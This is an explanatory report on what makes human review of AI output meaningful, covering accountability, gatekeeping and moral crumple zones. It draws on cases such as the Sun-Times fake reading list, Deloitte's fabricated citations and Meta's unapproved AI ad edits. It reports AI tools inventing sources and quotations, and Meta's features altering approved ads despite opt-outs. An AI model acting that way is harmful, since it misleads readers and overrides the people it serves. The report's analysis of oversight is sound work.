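# When human oversight of AI output is meaningful

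## What human oversight of AI output is

Human oversight of AI output is the supervision of an AI system or its output by at least one person who can influence what happens. The output may be a text, such as a press release or a reply to a customer, or a score or recommendation about a person, such as a credit rating or a flag for suspected fraud. Organisations that publish such texts or act on such scores often state that a person has checked them.

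In an invented example, a press officer at a company that makes water pumps receives an AI-drafted press release ten minutes before it is due to go out. It contains a sales figure, a quotation from the chief executive and a reference to a university study of pump efficiency. She reads it once, corrects the spelling of a product name and clicks "approve". The company can now truthfully tell journalists that a human reviewed the release. But an outsider can't tell from her approval whether she had seen the sales accounts, whether the chief executive said the quoted words, or whether she could have delayed the release without angering her manager.

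The press officer is a *reviewer*, a person who examines AI output, whether or not she can stop it or must answer for it. She is an *accountable gatekeeper* only if the release cannot go out without a named person's approval, she is that person, and she will have to explain herself and bear consequences if the release was wrong. Her click is a *sign-off*, the recorded act of approving a specific version of a text for release. If a colleague rewrites the headline at two minutes to four, nobody has signed off the new headline. If she clicked without examining the substance of the release, she was *rubber-stamping*. The corrected product name doesn't rule that out, since a person can fix a spelling without asking whether the sales figure is right.

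The university study may not exist. AI systems that write text sometimes produce *fabricated content*, meaning made-up facts, quotations or sources presented as real. People in public relations (PR) know about this problem. *AI Automates PR, But Human Intuition Still Rules*, a 2024 research summary from the University of Florida, lists fabricated content, and even invented communicators, among the threats to a brand's credibility. The research was based on interviews with 20 PR leaders in four countries.

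*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself, makes such content harder to catch. It can affect the press officer even if she has no conscious faith in the machine. The draft already contains a fluent sentence about the study, so it does not occur to her to look the study up. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision as equivalent in effect to an automated one when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it.

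### What counts as oversight

Overseeing AI output takes more than reading it. According to the EDPS, at least one person has to monitor the system's operations, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter definition, under which oversight is a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk. An organisation has to assign and train people to watch the output and step in when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, a press officer who happens to be copied in on a draft is not overseeing it, even if she spots an error.

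Whether approving AI output counts as overseeing it is disputed. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two positions a person can hold. She is a gate if nothing comes out until she acts, and a switch if output comes out by default but she can stop or change it, for example by vetoing it within a short period. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people at the switch, because anyone who must act for the process to run is part of the process. By that definition, a mandatory sign-off is not oversight, however routine it is, and neither is clicking "approve" on everything without judgement. They accept that one person may hold both positions, but warn that this brings conflicts of interest and automation bias. The press officer would hold both if she had asked the AI system for the draft herself an hour earlier.

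Their restriction fits publishing poorly, because approval before release is an ordinary form of control there. Below, "oversight" therefore covers gates as well as switches. Their argument still counts against anyone who treats the existence of a gate as proof that someone exercised judgement.

### Timing and level

A person can step in at three points. Before release, someone must approve a text before it goes out. During operation, someone monitors a system that answers people continuously, such as a customer-service chatbot, and can interrupt it. After release, a reviewer reads the logs or a sample of the released output and corrects what she can.

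The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux say more precisely that elapsed time matters less than whether someone can act before the particular output takes effect. For example, a reviewer can still correct a batch of letters held overnight for review, but not a chatbot's reply that a customer read two seconds ago.

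Review after release can therefore prevent only later errors. It may lead someone to change the system's settings or withdraw it, but the reader of the faulty text has already read it. The EDPS has a similar worry about sampling, in which reviewers check a representative part of a large volume of decisions. Harm may occur before the check, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may be affected by errors that nobody notices. A press office can publish a correction, but it cannot make sure that everyone who saw the release sees the correction.

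People can also set limits before the system runs, such as a rule that it may never draft quotations. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, provided that someone can observe how the system behaves and revise the rule; otherwise, the rule is just part of the design.

Oversight also varies in how much of the system's work a person looks at. Gaube and colleagues use a hospital to illustrate layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer tracks results across many patients and retrains the system if its performance drifts. A compliance officer enforces regulatory and contractual duties, and can use patient reports to demand retraining.

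In a press office, the officer checks a single release, while a colleague might count how many drafts contained made-up quotations each month and have the authority to withdraw the tool. Neither check can replace the other. If forty releases each quote one outside expert accurately, only someone who looks at all forty will notice that nearly all the experts are men. But that person, working from monthly totals, will miss a wrong sales figure in one release.

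### What people want from it

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who call for a human in a decision process rarely say what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles, from correcting errors to slowing a process down or preserving a job, and point out that not all of them serve accuracy. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five purposes of human control and argues that each requires a different arrangement. Four aims matter most for AI output: fewer errors, fairer treatment, someone to hold responsible, and public trust.

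The most obvious hope for human oversight is that it will reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used an automated system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. The system flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored. When no answer came, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93% without human involvement and 44% where a human reviewer took part. The audit wasn't an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so human review may not explain the whole gap. An error rate of 44% is also still poor. Even so, the figures are some evidence in favour of human review.

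The evidence on fairness is less encouraging. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and lending. Some participants saw recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which had been designed to reduce bias, and others saw none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A person who reviews an AI system's recommendations may therefore pass on any unfairness in them.

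As Davidovic points out, a machine can't be held responsible in any meaningful sense, so a person has to be. An organisation that only wants someone to be responsible can place that person almost anywhere in the process, even arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear. But if it wants oversight to improve safety, it has to find out empirically where a person reduces harm.

Human oversight can build trust without improving safety at all. Davidovic gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with a human back-up, who may reassure pedestrians and the wider public while making no statistical difference to safety. The press officer's ten minutes may be similar, since they let the company reassure journalists but don't stop the made-up study from going out at four o'clock.

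Organisations have a motive to settle for this. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and they observe that a human may make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons are accurate. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the promise of human oversight as one of AI developers' most popular answers to public concern, and argues that too few people examine what the promise means. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

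### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Writers on oversight often use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms. *Humanwashing* notes that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, insists that human input be "meaningful". The EU's AI Act asks for "effective" oversight of high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) tries to distinguish the two. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality, by a person with the power and position to monitor the system in substance. It defines effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Both definitions include better decisions, so it is hard to find a case that meets one but not the other.

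The distinction between a check and its results is clearer. In this report, a check is meaningful when the reviewer examines the substance of the output and can really change or stop it. It is effective to the extent that it leads to fewer faulty outputs, or less harm, than there would be without it. A meaningful check can be ineffective. For example, a press officer who has an hour, the accounts and full authority may still miss the wrong figure.

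The reviewer may also replace a correct figure with a wrong one, which makes oversight less effective, just as missing an error does. Under the most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe, a person corrects erroneous outputs and leaves sound ones alone, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. How close a reviewer comes to this standard depends on her means of intervening, her information, her freedom to act and her intentions, and the employer controls much of that.

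### Professional communicators and AI drafts

A professional communicator is someone paid to write or approve public messages for an organisation or publication, such as a PR officer, corporate writer or editor. At least in PR, AI drafting is already common. Muck Rack, a PR software company, surveyed 564 PR professionals in December 2025 and found that 76% used generative AI. The Public Relations Society of America's *Majority of PR Pros Using AI, Survey Finds* (2026) reports this figure and adds that it has hardly changed in a year. It also reports that 74% use AI to write and create content and 86% to edit and refine work (presumably shares of the AI users, since 86% is more than the share who use AI at all). A press officer may therefore receive a text that AI drafted and a colleague revised, or the reverse, and fabricated content can enter in either case.

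98% of respondents say that they always or often edit the text that AI generates. This is only partly reassuring, because they were describing their own habits and editing can mean anything from tracing a source to moving a comma. Many also work without written rules. According to University of Minnesota's *Attitudes towards AI in public relations and the general public* (2026), which summarises the same survey, 51% work somewhere with a policy on AI use, up from 21% in 2024, and 43% say that their employer offers training. If PRSA's *Long Hours, Fewer Reporter Responses, AI Optimization* (2026) is right about their working hours, they also have little time to spare.

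Only 12% of the AI users in the survey use AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending replies or posting without a person prompting each step. So in most press offices, a person presumably still sends out the release.

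## The difference between reviewing a text and answering for it

Suppose the sales figure in the pump company's press release turns out to be wrong. The press officer who clicked "approve" may face few consequences, because three colleagues also approved it and nobody recorded who checked what. Or she may lose her job, although her manager had told her the release would go out at four o'clock whatever she thought of it. She reviewed the release in both cases, but she wasn't an accountable gatekeeper in either.

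Answering for a text has five elements. The person can withhold the text, the organisation has named her as the one who decides, and she has a duty to explain her decision. Another person or a body can question her and judge her explanation, and she may face consequences. The power to withhold matters until the text is released, while the duty to explain matters mostly afterwards, so an organisation can easily provide one without the other.

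### Answering to someone

Research on government offers a precise account of what it takes to answer for something. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted to establish whether EU officials and agencies were accountable, but found the word too vague for the purpose. People used it to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency or good conduct in general, and he compares the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

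His own, narrow definition is that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a superior or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court or an audit office.

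For the press officer, the forum might be a communications director who asks her where the sales figure came from. She is accountable in Bovens's sense if she has to justify what she did and the director can reject her explanation and take her off product launches. If the director only reminds the whole department to be careful with AI, she isn't accountable in this sense, because she doesn't have to explain what she did.

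Bovens argues that accountability requires possible sanctions, because without them the actor merely provides information. Some scholars disagree and think it is enough for the actor to explain themselves and hear a judgement. For Bovens, sanctions only have to be possible, so a director who hears a good explanation and takes no action has still held the press officer to account. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Consequences range from fines to the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister. A court that penalises a lawyer for citing invented cases both judges the conduct and imposes the consequence.

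By this standard, a public statement that "a human reviewed this text" provides very little accountability. It is addressed to everyone, so nobody in particular is responsible for examining it, and readers can't require the company to show what the reviewer did. Bovens similarly argues that transparency alone isn't accountability, because open records help a forum but don't guarantee that any forum will scrutinise them. A log of sign-offs is useful in the same limited way, by showing the director whom to question.

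The actor can be an organisation, so a company may be accountable for a press release even if nobody inside it is. Naming a person deals with a different problem, which is that responsibility can be spread across several people. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Isn’t Killing Marketing Accountability, It’s Exposing Who Never Had It*, Guy Hanson, an executive at the email marketing firm Validity, describes large companies in which a mistake can pass through three or four sign-offs without anyone treating it as fully theirs. He draws on conversations with clients and gives no count, but the mechanism is plausible because each approver can assume that another has checked. In small teams, he sees one person who clearly owns the campaign but has no time left to check it.

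Bovens was writing about people who exercise public authority, and some of their forums, such as parliaments and courts, work largely in the open. A press officer usually answers to her employer in private. The pump company could satisfy his definition in a meeting that no customer hears about, so it matters whom she answers to as well as whether she answers at all. Accountability also concerns what someone has already done. Bovens adds that it can be preventive too, and experimenters have tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to explain themselves.

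His definition concerns the actor's own conduct, though it doesn't mention power over the outcome. If the press officer could read the release but had no say in whether it went out, she has to justify only how she read it. A director who asks her to justify the publication is asking her to defend someone else's decision.

### The power to withhold

Legal scholars use the term gatekeepers for private parties who can disrupt other people's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examines laws that make them liable if they fail to do so. An accountant is a typical example. A company that plans to sell shares fraudulently may need her to certify its accounts, and it can't go ahead if she refuses. Because she gains only her fee while the company may gain a fortune, a penalty too small to deter the company may still deter her.

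Kraakman sets four conditions for making such people liable. First, the misconduct must be serious, and it must be the case that practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it. Second, the gatekeeper's private incentives, such as concern for her reputation, must be too weak to make her act. Third, she must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other gatekeepers they could turn to. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce her to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

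These conditions apply only partly to AI drafts. A penalty can't deter an AI system from inventing a university study, so the closest equivalent to the wrongdoer is the company, which chose the system and set the deadline. If a regulator or a customer can make the company pay for a false claim, punishing the press officer as well may achieve little. The case for personal liability is stronger where the company profits from publishing quickly and rarely pays for its errors.

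The condition that a gatekeeper must reliably stop misconduct is harder to meet in a press office than in an accountancy firm. An accountant who refuses may lose a client, but a press officer's only client is her employer. If she refuses, her manager can ask a colleague to approve the release instead. Her refusal stops the release only if nobody can bypass it, for example because the company's rules send refused releases to someone outside her manager's control.

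Some claims are harder to check than others, even within a single release. Looking up the university study may take a few minutes, and confirming the quotation takes a call to the chief executive's office. Checking the sales figure takes access to the accounts, which she may not have. If the company punishes her for errors of all three kinds but gives her ten minutes, she can protect herself only by refusing nearly everything, and a press officer who did that would soon lose her job. Kraakman's framework therefore implies that her employer should give her the time and access she needs for these checks before it starts assigning blame.

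News researchers use "gatekeeper" in an older sense that has little to do with liability. White (1950), in *The "Gate Keeper"*, studied an American newspaper editor, whom he called "Mr. Gates", who chose which news agency stories to print. For a week in 1949, the editor kept the stories he rejected and wrote down why. He used about a tenth of the material. Some of his reasons were practical, such as lack of space, but White concluded that the choices were highly subjective and depended on the editor's experience and attitudes.

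Mr. Gates could keep a story out of the paper, just as the press officer can block a text if her power is real. But he was selecting stories, which is different from vouching for them. A press officer who asks an AI system for five drafts and picks the best one is a gatekeeper in White's sense. Even if she has excellent taste, all five drafts may cite the same non-existent study.

### Blame without control

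An organisation can also make someone answer for a result that she could barely influence. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people come to blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system over which the operator had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's cases, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

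Elish draws on a small number of well-known accidents, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Her definition also leaves room for dispute, since limited control is still some control. The person blamed will tend to say she could do nothing, and the organisation will point to an action she could have taken.

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram are having this dispute with Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta's AI tools can change an advertisement after the advertiser has uploaded it, such as by translating the text or generating new images. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on reporting by the trade magazine Adweek, describes new commercial terms that take effect on 30 October 2026. They make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever the AI features create or change, including features that Meta switches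 on. Advertisers were already responsible for AI output under earlier wording, but that wording was written on the assumption that they had chosen to use the tools. Businesses accept the new terms by continuing to advertise and don't have to sign them.

Some of these changes matter legally and commercially as well as aesthetically. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* that the tools offered customers discounts even where promotions were off. The advertiser then has to decide whether to honour an offer it did not approve.

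A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that advertisers are responsible for reviewing AI output, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. This would be reasonable if advertisers could reliably turn the features off, because an advertiser who never looked at her settings would then have failed to use a control she had.

Several advertisers say they can't reliably opt out of Meta's AI changes to their ads. Some agencies told Business Insider about a bug that switched the AI settings back on. Read, who runs the clothing brand Snag, told Glossy that she had to opt out of each feature individually for every post, and that Meta still altered some of Snag's ads. In June 2026, the outdoor retailer REI ran an ad showing a bicycle with handlebars at both ends, and the picture stayed up for a week. Thubron reports in *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad* that REI said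 Meta had automatically enrolled it in the tool that altered the picture.

These companies have a motive to blame Meta, and outsiders can't easily tell a forgotten setting from a faulty one. But the companies' complaints are very similar, and an advertiser with hundreds of live campaigns can't watch them all continuously. At least when Meta overrides an advertiser's refusal, the advertiser is in a moral crumple zone.

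In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica, which edits its own articles, published one with quotations that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article soon afterwards. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) describes a serious failure of the site's standards and a breach of its written AI policy, and reports that a review of recent work found no further cases. The site could have held the article back, and it answered publicly for publishing it, so having both the power to block a text and responsibility for it doesn't guarantee a good check.

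Power and answerability can thus occur in any combination:

| | Answers for the text | Doesn't answer for the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Can stop it** | Accountable gatekeeper: Ars Technica could have held back its article, and publicly retracted it. | Control without accountability: Meta can alter an advertisement while its terms leave the risk with the advertiser. |
| **Can't stop it** | Moral crumple zone: an advertiser refuses the AI features, Meta applies them anyway, and customers blame the advertiser. | Onlooker: a colleague who is copied in on a draft points out an error, and the writer is free to ignore her. |

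Onlookers can be useful because they may know more about the subject than anyone with authority over the text, and they have no deadline to meet. But an organisation that counts an onlooker as its human check has no way to stop the text and no one to ask about it later.

### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of the titles and descriptions were false, according to an apology by the newspaper's chief executive, Melissa Bell, which Logan reposted on a writers' forum. The authors were real. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* gives the example of *Tidewater*, a novel that the list attributed to Isabel Allende but that she never wrote.

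PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* reports that Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, produced the list with AI tools including ChatGPT and Claude. He wrote it for King Features, a syndication service owned by the media company Hearst. King Features supplied the supplement to newspapers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran it.

Buscaglia saw the list before publication and could have stopped it by looking up the titles. According to PEN America, he said afterwards that he normally tries to verify what AI gives him but had missed this content entirely, and that "the story ran as is". An editor at King Features could also have stopped it, but Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear who there was responsible for editing his work. Each newspaper could have refused to print the section or asked someone to read it first.

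The Sun-Times at first told readers that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the list, in a reply that Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List* reproduces. The Inquirer also said its newsroom had no part in producing the supplement. These statements clear both newsrooms of missing the error, but they also mean that the two newspapers put their names on pages their own editors hadn't checked. Readers who found the list in the Sun-Times had little reason to suspect this.

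Buscaglia answered for the list most visibly. He wrote on Facebook that he was completely at fault, and he doubted that his career would recover. King Features said it would no longer work with him. Bell apologised to readers. The Inquirer's publisher, Lisa Hughes, called the use of AI "a violation of our own internal policies", according to Axios' *Philadelphia Inquirer prints summer reading list full of AI-generated fake titles* (2025). The paper removed the section from its electronic edition. TribLive reports that Chicago Public Media, speaking for the Sun-Times, told readers it had to consider new processes and partnerships.

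Buscaglia wasn't in a moral crumple zone, because he chose the tools and could easily have checked their output. But the heaviest personal consequences fell on him, the person closest to the draft. The companies that handled the list after him had stronger reasons to be suspicious, because a stranger had written it, yet as far as the public could tell, no named person there had to approve it. If King Features replaces Buscaglia with another freelancer and changes nothing else, the next list will be reviewed no better.

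### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consulting firm Deloitte had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the Australian government's use of automated penalties in the welfare system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the resulting report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

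The department published a corrected version in October, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. The Associated Press reported that month that the firm would repay the final instalment of its fee, and that the department considered the report's substance and recommendations unaffected.

Deloitte could have traced the references and stopped the report before delivering it, and the department could have done the same before publishing it. Rudge, who had no power over the report, caught the problem because he knew the literature well enough to be surprised by it. He was an onlooker, as the table uses the term, but he did the checking that the people with authority had not done, or had not done well enough.

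This case comes closer to Bovens's model than the reading list does. Deloitte had a specific forum, its client, which could ask questions, judge the work and recover money. The refund gave Deloitte as a firm a reason to check its next report more carefully, but it did not settle which person should have checked this one. The department, as the client, had also published the faulty text, so it was judging a failure it had contributed to.

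The department's assurance about the recommendations is also weaker than it sounds. A conclusion can still be right without a false footnote if other evidence supports it. But readers use references to check whether that evidence exists, and anyone who followed the false references in the July version would have found nothing.

### The bookshop advertisement

Abigail Hogue, a photographer and marketer, shot a Valentine's Day campaign in 2026 for a small bookshop, Quite Literally Books. About 12 hours after the campaign began, friends sent her screenshots in which the text was garbled and the books looked like imitations of the real ones. These details come from 8seneca's *Meta Is Changing Your Ads With AI* (2026), an outsourcing company's blog post that summarizes Business Insider's investigation. The Next Web's account of the same investigation also reports that Meta's AI garbled the text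 and distorted the products, and adds that friends accused Hogue of posting "AI slop".

Nobody had skipped a check before launch. Hogue had taken the original pictures and knew them better than anyone. But she had approved the version she uploaded, and customers saw a different one. The same thing would happen to the press officer if a colleague rewrote her headline at two minutes to four, though the colleague might have told her. EU rules on AI-generated text also have to deal with changes after sign-off.

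Meta could have prevented the alteration by asking Hogue first, but Hogue could have prevented it only if she had known the feature was on and had been able to keep it off. It is unclear whether she overlooked a default setting or ran into the bug that agencies described, and the answer affects how much blame she deserves. When she found out, she turned off the AI features and republished the advertisements.

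Hanson criticises the tool for making an unrequested change without flagging it, and the process for never comparing the live advertisement with the approved file. He recommends either locking approved material against automated changes or checking live advertisements within 24 hours of launch. The check would have been too slow here, since Hogue's friends noticed the damage after about 12 hours. A lock would have prevented the damage, provided it blocked changes by Meta's system.

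Hogue spent hours with Meta's customer service, whose representatives called the alteration a "glitch" and a "one-off occurrence", according to 8seneca. She asked for a refund, but the bookshop still hadn't received one when Business Insider published its investigation in July. Her friends saw her as the author of the ruined pictures, so she had to explain a change that Meta had made, while Meta owed her no comparable explanation. She could question Meta but couldn't compel a proper answer or impose a consequence, so Meta was not accountable to her in Bovens's terms.

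In theory she could advertise elsewhere. Robert Webster, the head of an agency that manages about $500 million a year in advertising, doubts that threatening to leave has much effect, because most advertisers can't realistically leave Meta. A large advertiser may get more help. One agency told Business Insider that a Meta representative had offered to check its advertisements by hand before a big launch.

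## What a person needs in order to oversee effectively

In another invented example, a burst main has let bacteria into the drinking water of 6,000 households, and a health department has to tell them to boil it. An AI system drafts a public notice that lists the affected streets, gives a helpline number and explains how to boil the water. The draft also wrongly states that water from a filter jug is safe to drink without boiling. Ordinary filter jugs don't reliably remove bacteria. A communications officer checks the notice before it goes out.

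*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. It counts an overseer as effective if and only if he has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, so the officer needs all four and nothing more. "Effective" here means that he is in a position to reduce risk reliably. Whether faulty notices actually become rarer when he checks them is a separate, empirical question.

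### The four conditions

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer has it if he can hold or rewrite the notice before residents receive it. Without it, he may ring the duty doctor and learn that the advice about filter jugs is wrong, but be unable to stop the notice going out at six o'clock because the publishing software doesn't require his approval.

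The officer's lack of power is harder to notice if he has what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to give him influence. Their examples are broken stop buttons and workplaces that ignore the overseer's actions by default. Another would be a "reject" button that sends a message to an inbox nobody opens until morning. But the officer would still have causal power if his only way to stop the notice were a drastic one, such as taking the department's whole website offline, even if he were very reluctant to use it.

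*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to decide well in it. The officer has to recognise that the notice may be wrong, and know what he can do about it and what would happen if he did. If he has only the draft to go on, the advice about filter jugs sounds sensible and he approves it. He would also fail if he doubted the advice but didn't know that he was allowed to hold a notice, or which doctor was on duty. He doesn't need to know how filters or the AI system work, as long as he knows that a doctor must confirm medical claims and he can reach one.

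*Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Someone who is drunk, severely short of sleep or having a seizure may lack it. A healthy person in a badly designed job may lack it too. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and finds the work so uneventful that they can't keep their mind on it. The officer might receive the notice at the end of a sixteen-hour shift, after forty routine ones. The doctor has the guidance on filter jugs open in the next window, but he looks at the sentence without taking it in, and giving him more documents wouldn't help.

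Self-control overlaps with epistemic access because an inattentive officer also fails to learn what he needs to know. Sterz and colleagues accept that people often need self-control before they can have knowledge or power, but they keep it separate because someone can be fully alert and still lack information or a working button. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a working group at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, kept all four conditions. But the abstract for Langer and Sterz's presentation of the account there combined control with power and listed only three.

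*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. The officer must want to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests. Holding the notice overnight to perfect its wording wouldn't suit his role, because people would be drinking the water in the meantime. He could also have everything else he needs and still lack fitting intentions. Suppose that his managers rank officers by how quickly they issue notices, and he approves the sentence about filter jugs, despite suspecting that it is wrong, because calling the doctor would take ten minutes.

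An officer with worse motives could delete a street from the list to hide a contractor's mistake. Residents would then be safer if he had no power over the notice. Conflicting duties can also distort a decent person's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair AI recommendations and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting candidates who look weaker, she can't do both jobs well.

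### Responsibility, competence and degree

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. They adapt this from philosophical accounts on which a person is responsible for an outcome if she could affect it, knew enough about her situation and was in control of her own actions. On this view, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The officer who approved the notice to save ten minutes was fully responsible but ineffective, while the officer with the useless "reject" button wasn't responsible for the error, even if his job description assigned him that responsibility.

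The second officer would be in a moral crumple zone if his director dismissed him anyway, and the four conditions help explain why that would be unfair. The conditions allow more than one person to be responsible. If the director also knew about the error and could have stopped the notice, he would share responsibility with an officer who had a working button. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one, because legal responsibility differs between countries and areas of law.

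Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because being competent at a task means, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. A competent officer is more likely to get the information he needs and to use his power well. But a former doctor who can't stop the notice isn't an effective overseer, while a trainee with a good checklist and the duty doctor's number might be.

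Effectiveness also comes in degrees. When Sterz and colleagues call someone effective, they mean effective enough for the context. An officer who checks library opening hours needs less knowledge than one who checks medical advice, and can still be effective when more tired. For this reason, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague and don't try to settle how much is enough. An employer who wants to call its reviewers effective can easily exploit this vagueness, unless someone else sets the threshold.

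Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that tend to help or hinder an overseer, ranging from training to time pressure. Accountability can do both. An overseer who expects to explain his decisions may check more carefully. But if he has to file a report every time he overrules the system, and doubts that he can justify doing so, he may let a bad output through. They say many of these effects still need empirical research.

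### Meaningful human control

Another account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without explaining what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define it with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when they act from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

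A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Its output would have to change if those reasons or facts changed, so happening to be right isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but responded to the snow behind the wolves. A drafting system that tells people to boil their water after every contamination alert has a similar defect. Its advice is right when the contaminant is bacteria, but it would give the same advice after a chemical spill, when boiling may not make the water safe. The department's arrangements as a whole could still track the facts if the officer would notice the difference.

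The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who can't control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. An officer who got drunk before his shift would likewise lack self-control when the notice arrived. To hold him responsible, Sterz and colleagues would have to apply their conditions to the moment when he started drinking.

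The two accounts agree about many cases. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that being present, or pressing a button when a light comes on, is enough for control. But the accounts would disagree about at least three kinds of case.

One is a system that acts when nobody is watching. Suppose the department installs a sensor that triggers a fixed boil-water notice whenever it detects bacteria at night. Doctors wrote the notice, and the head of the department understands the sensor's limits and accepts that residents will hold her responsible. The system could then be under meaningful human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, because they don't require anyone to act just before the effect. But nobody effectively oversees that night's notice under the four conditions, because nobody can stop it. The head of the department may still effectively oversee the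 system over a longer period.

The accounts also disagree about overseers with bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and her culpability is clear. Sterz and colleagues would call her an ineffective overseer because her intentions don't fit the role. The same would be true of an officer who deleted a street to protect a contractor.

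The accounts also differ when one person understands the system and another feels responsible for it. Imagine that an engineer at the AI company knows the drafting system invents medical advice, but assumes the department will catch it. The officer accepts that the notice is his responsibility, but believes the system is reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar split between programmers and commanders, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because no one both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Sterz and colleagues don't require anyone to feel responsible. If the engineer could have fixed the fault or warned the department, and was in charge of his own actions, he meets their conditions for moral responsibility. This verdict seems better, because otherwise people could escape responsibility by assuming it belonged to someone else.

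The disagreements partly reflect different aims. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says the purpose of such control is to avoid situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Knowing that the commander is to blame serves this purpose, but it doesn't protect her victims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to prevent harm, by ensuring that someone is able and motivated to act. But their account allows officers to have bad intentions, so a department that wants fewer wrong notices needs to ask about those intentions.

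### Green's objection

Both accounts describe conditions that people must meet for oversight to work. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people usually don't meet them. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material on risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These seven don't define "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements: the person can overrule the algorithm, understands it, and doesn't depend on it.

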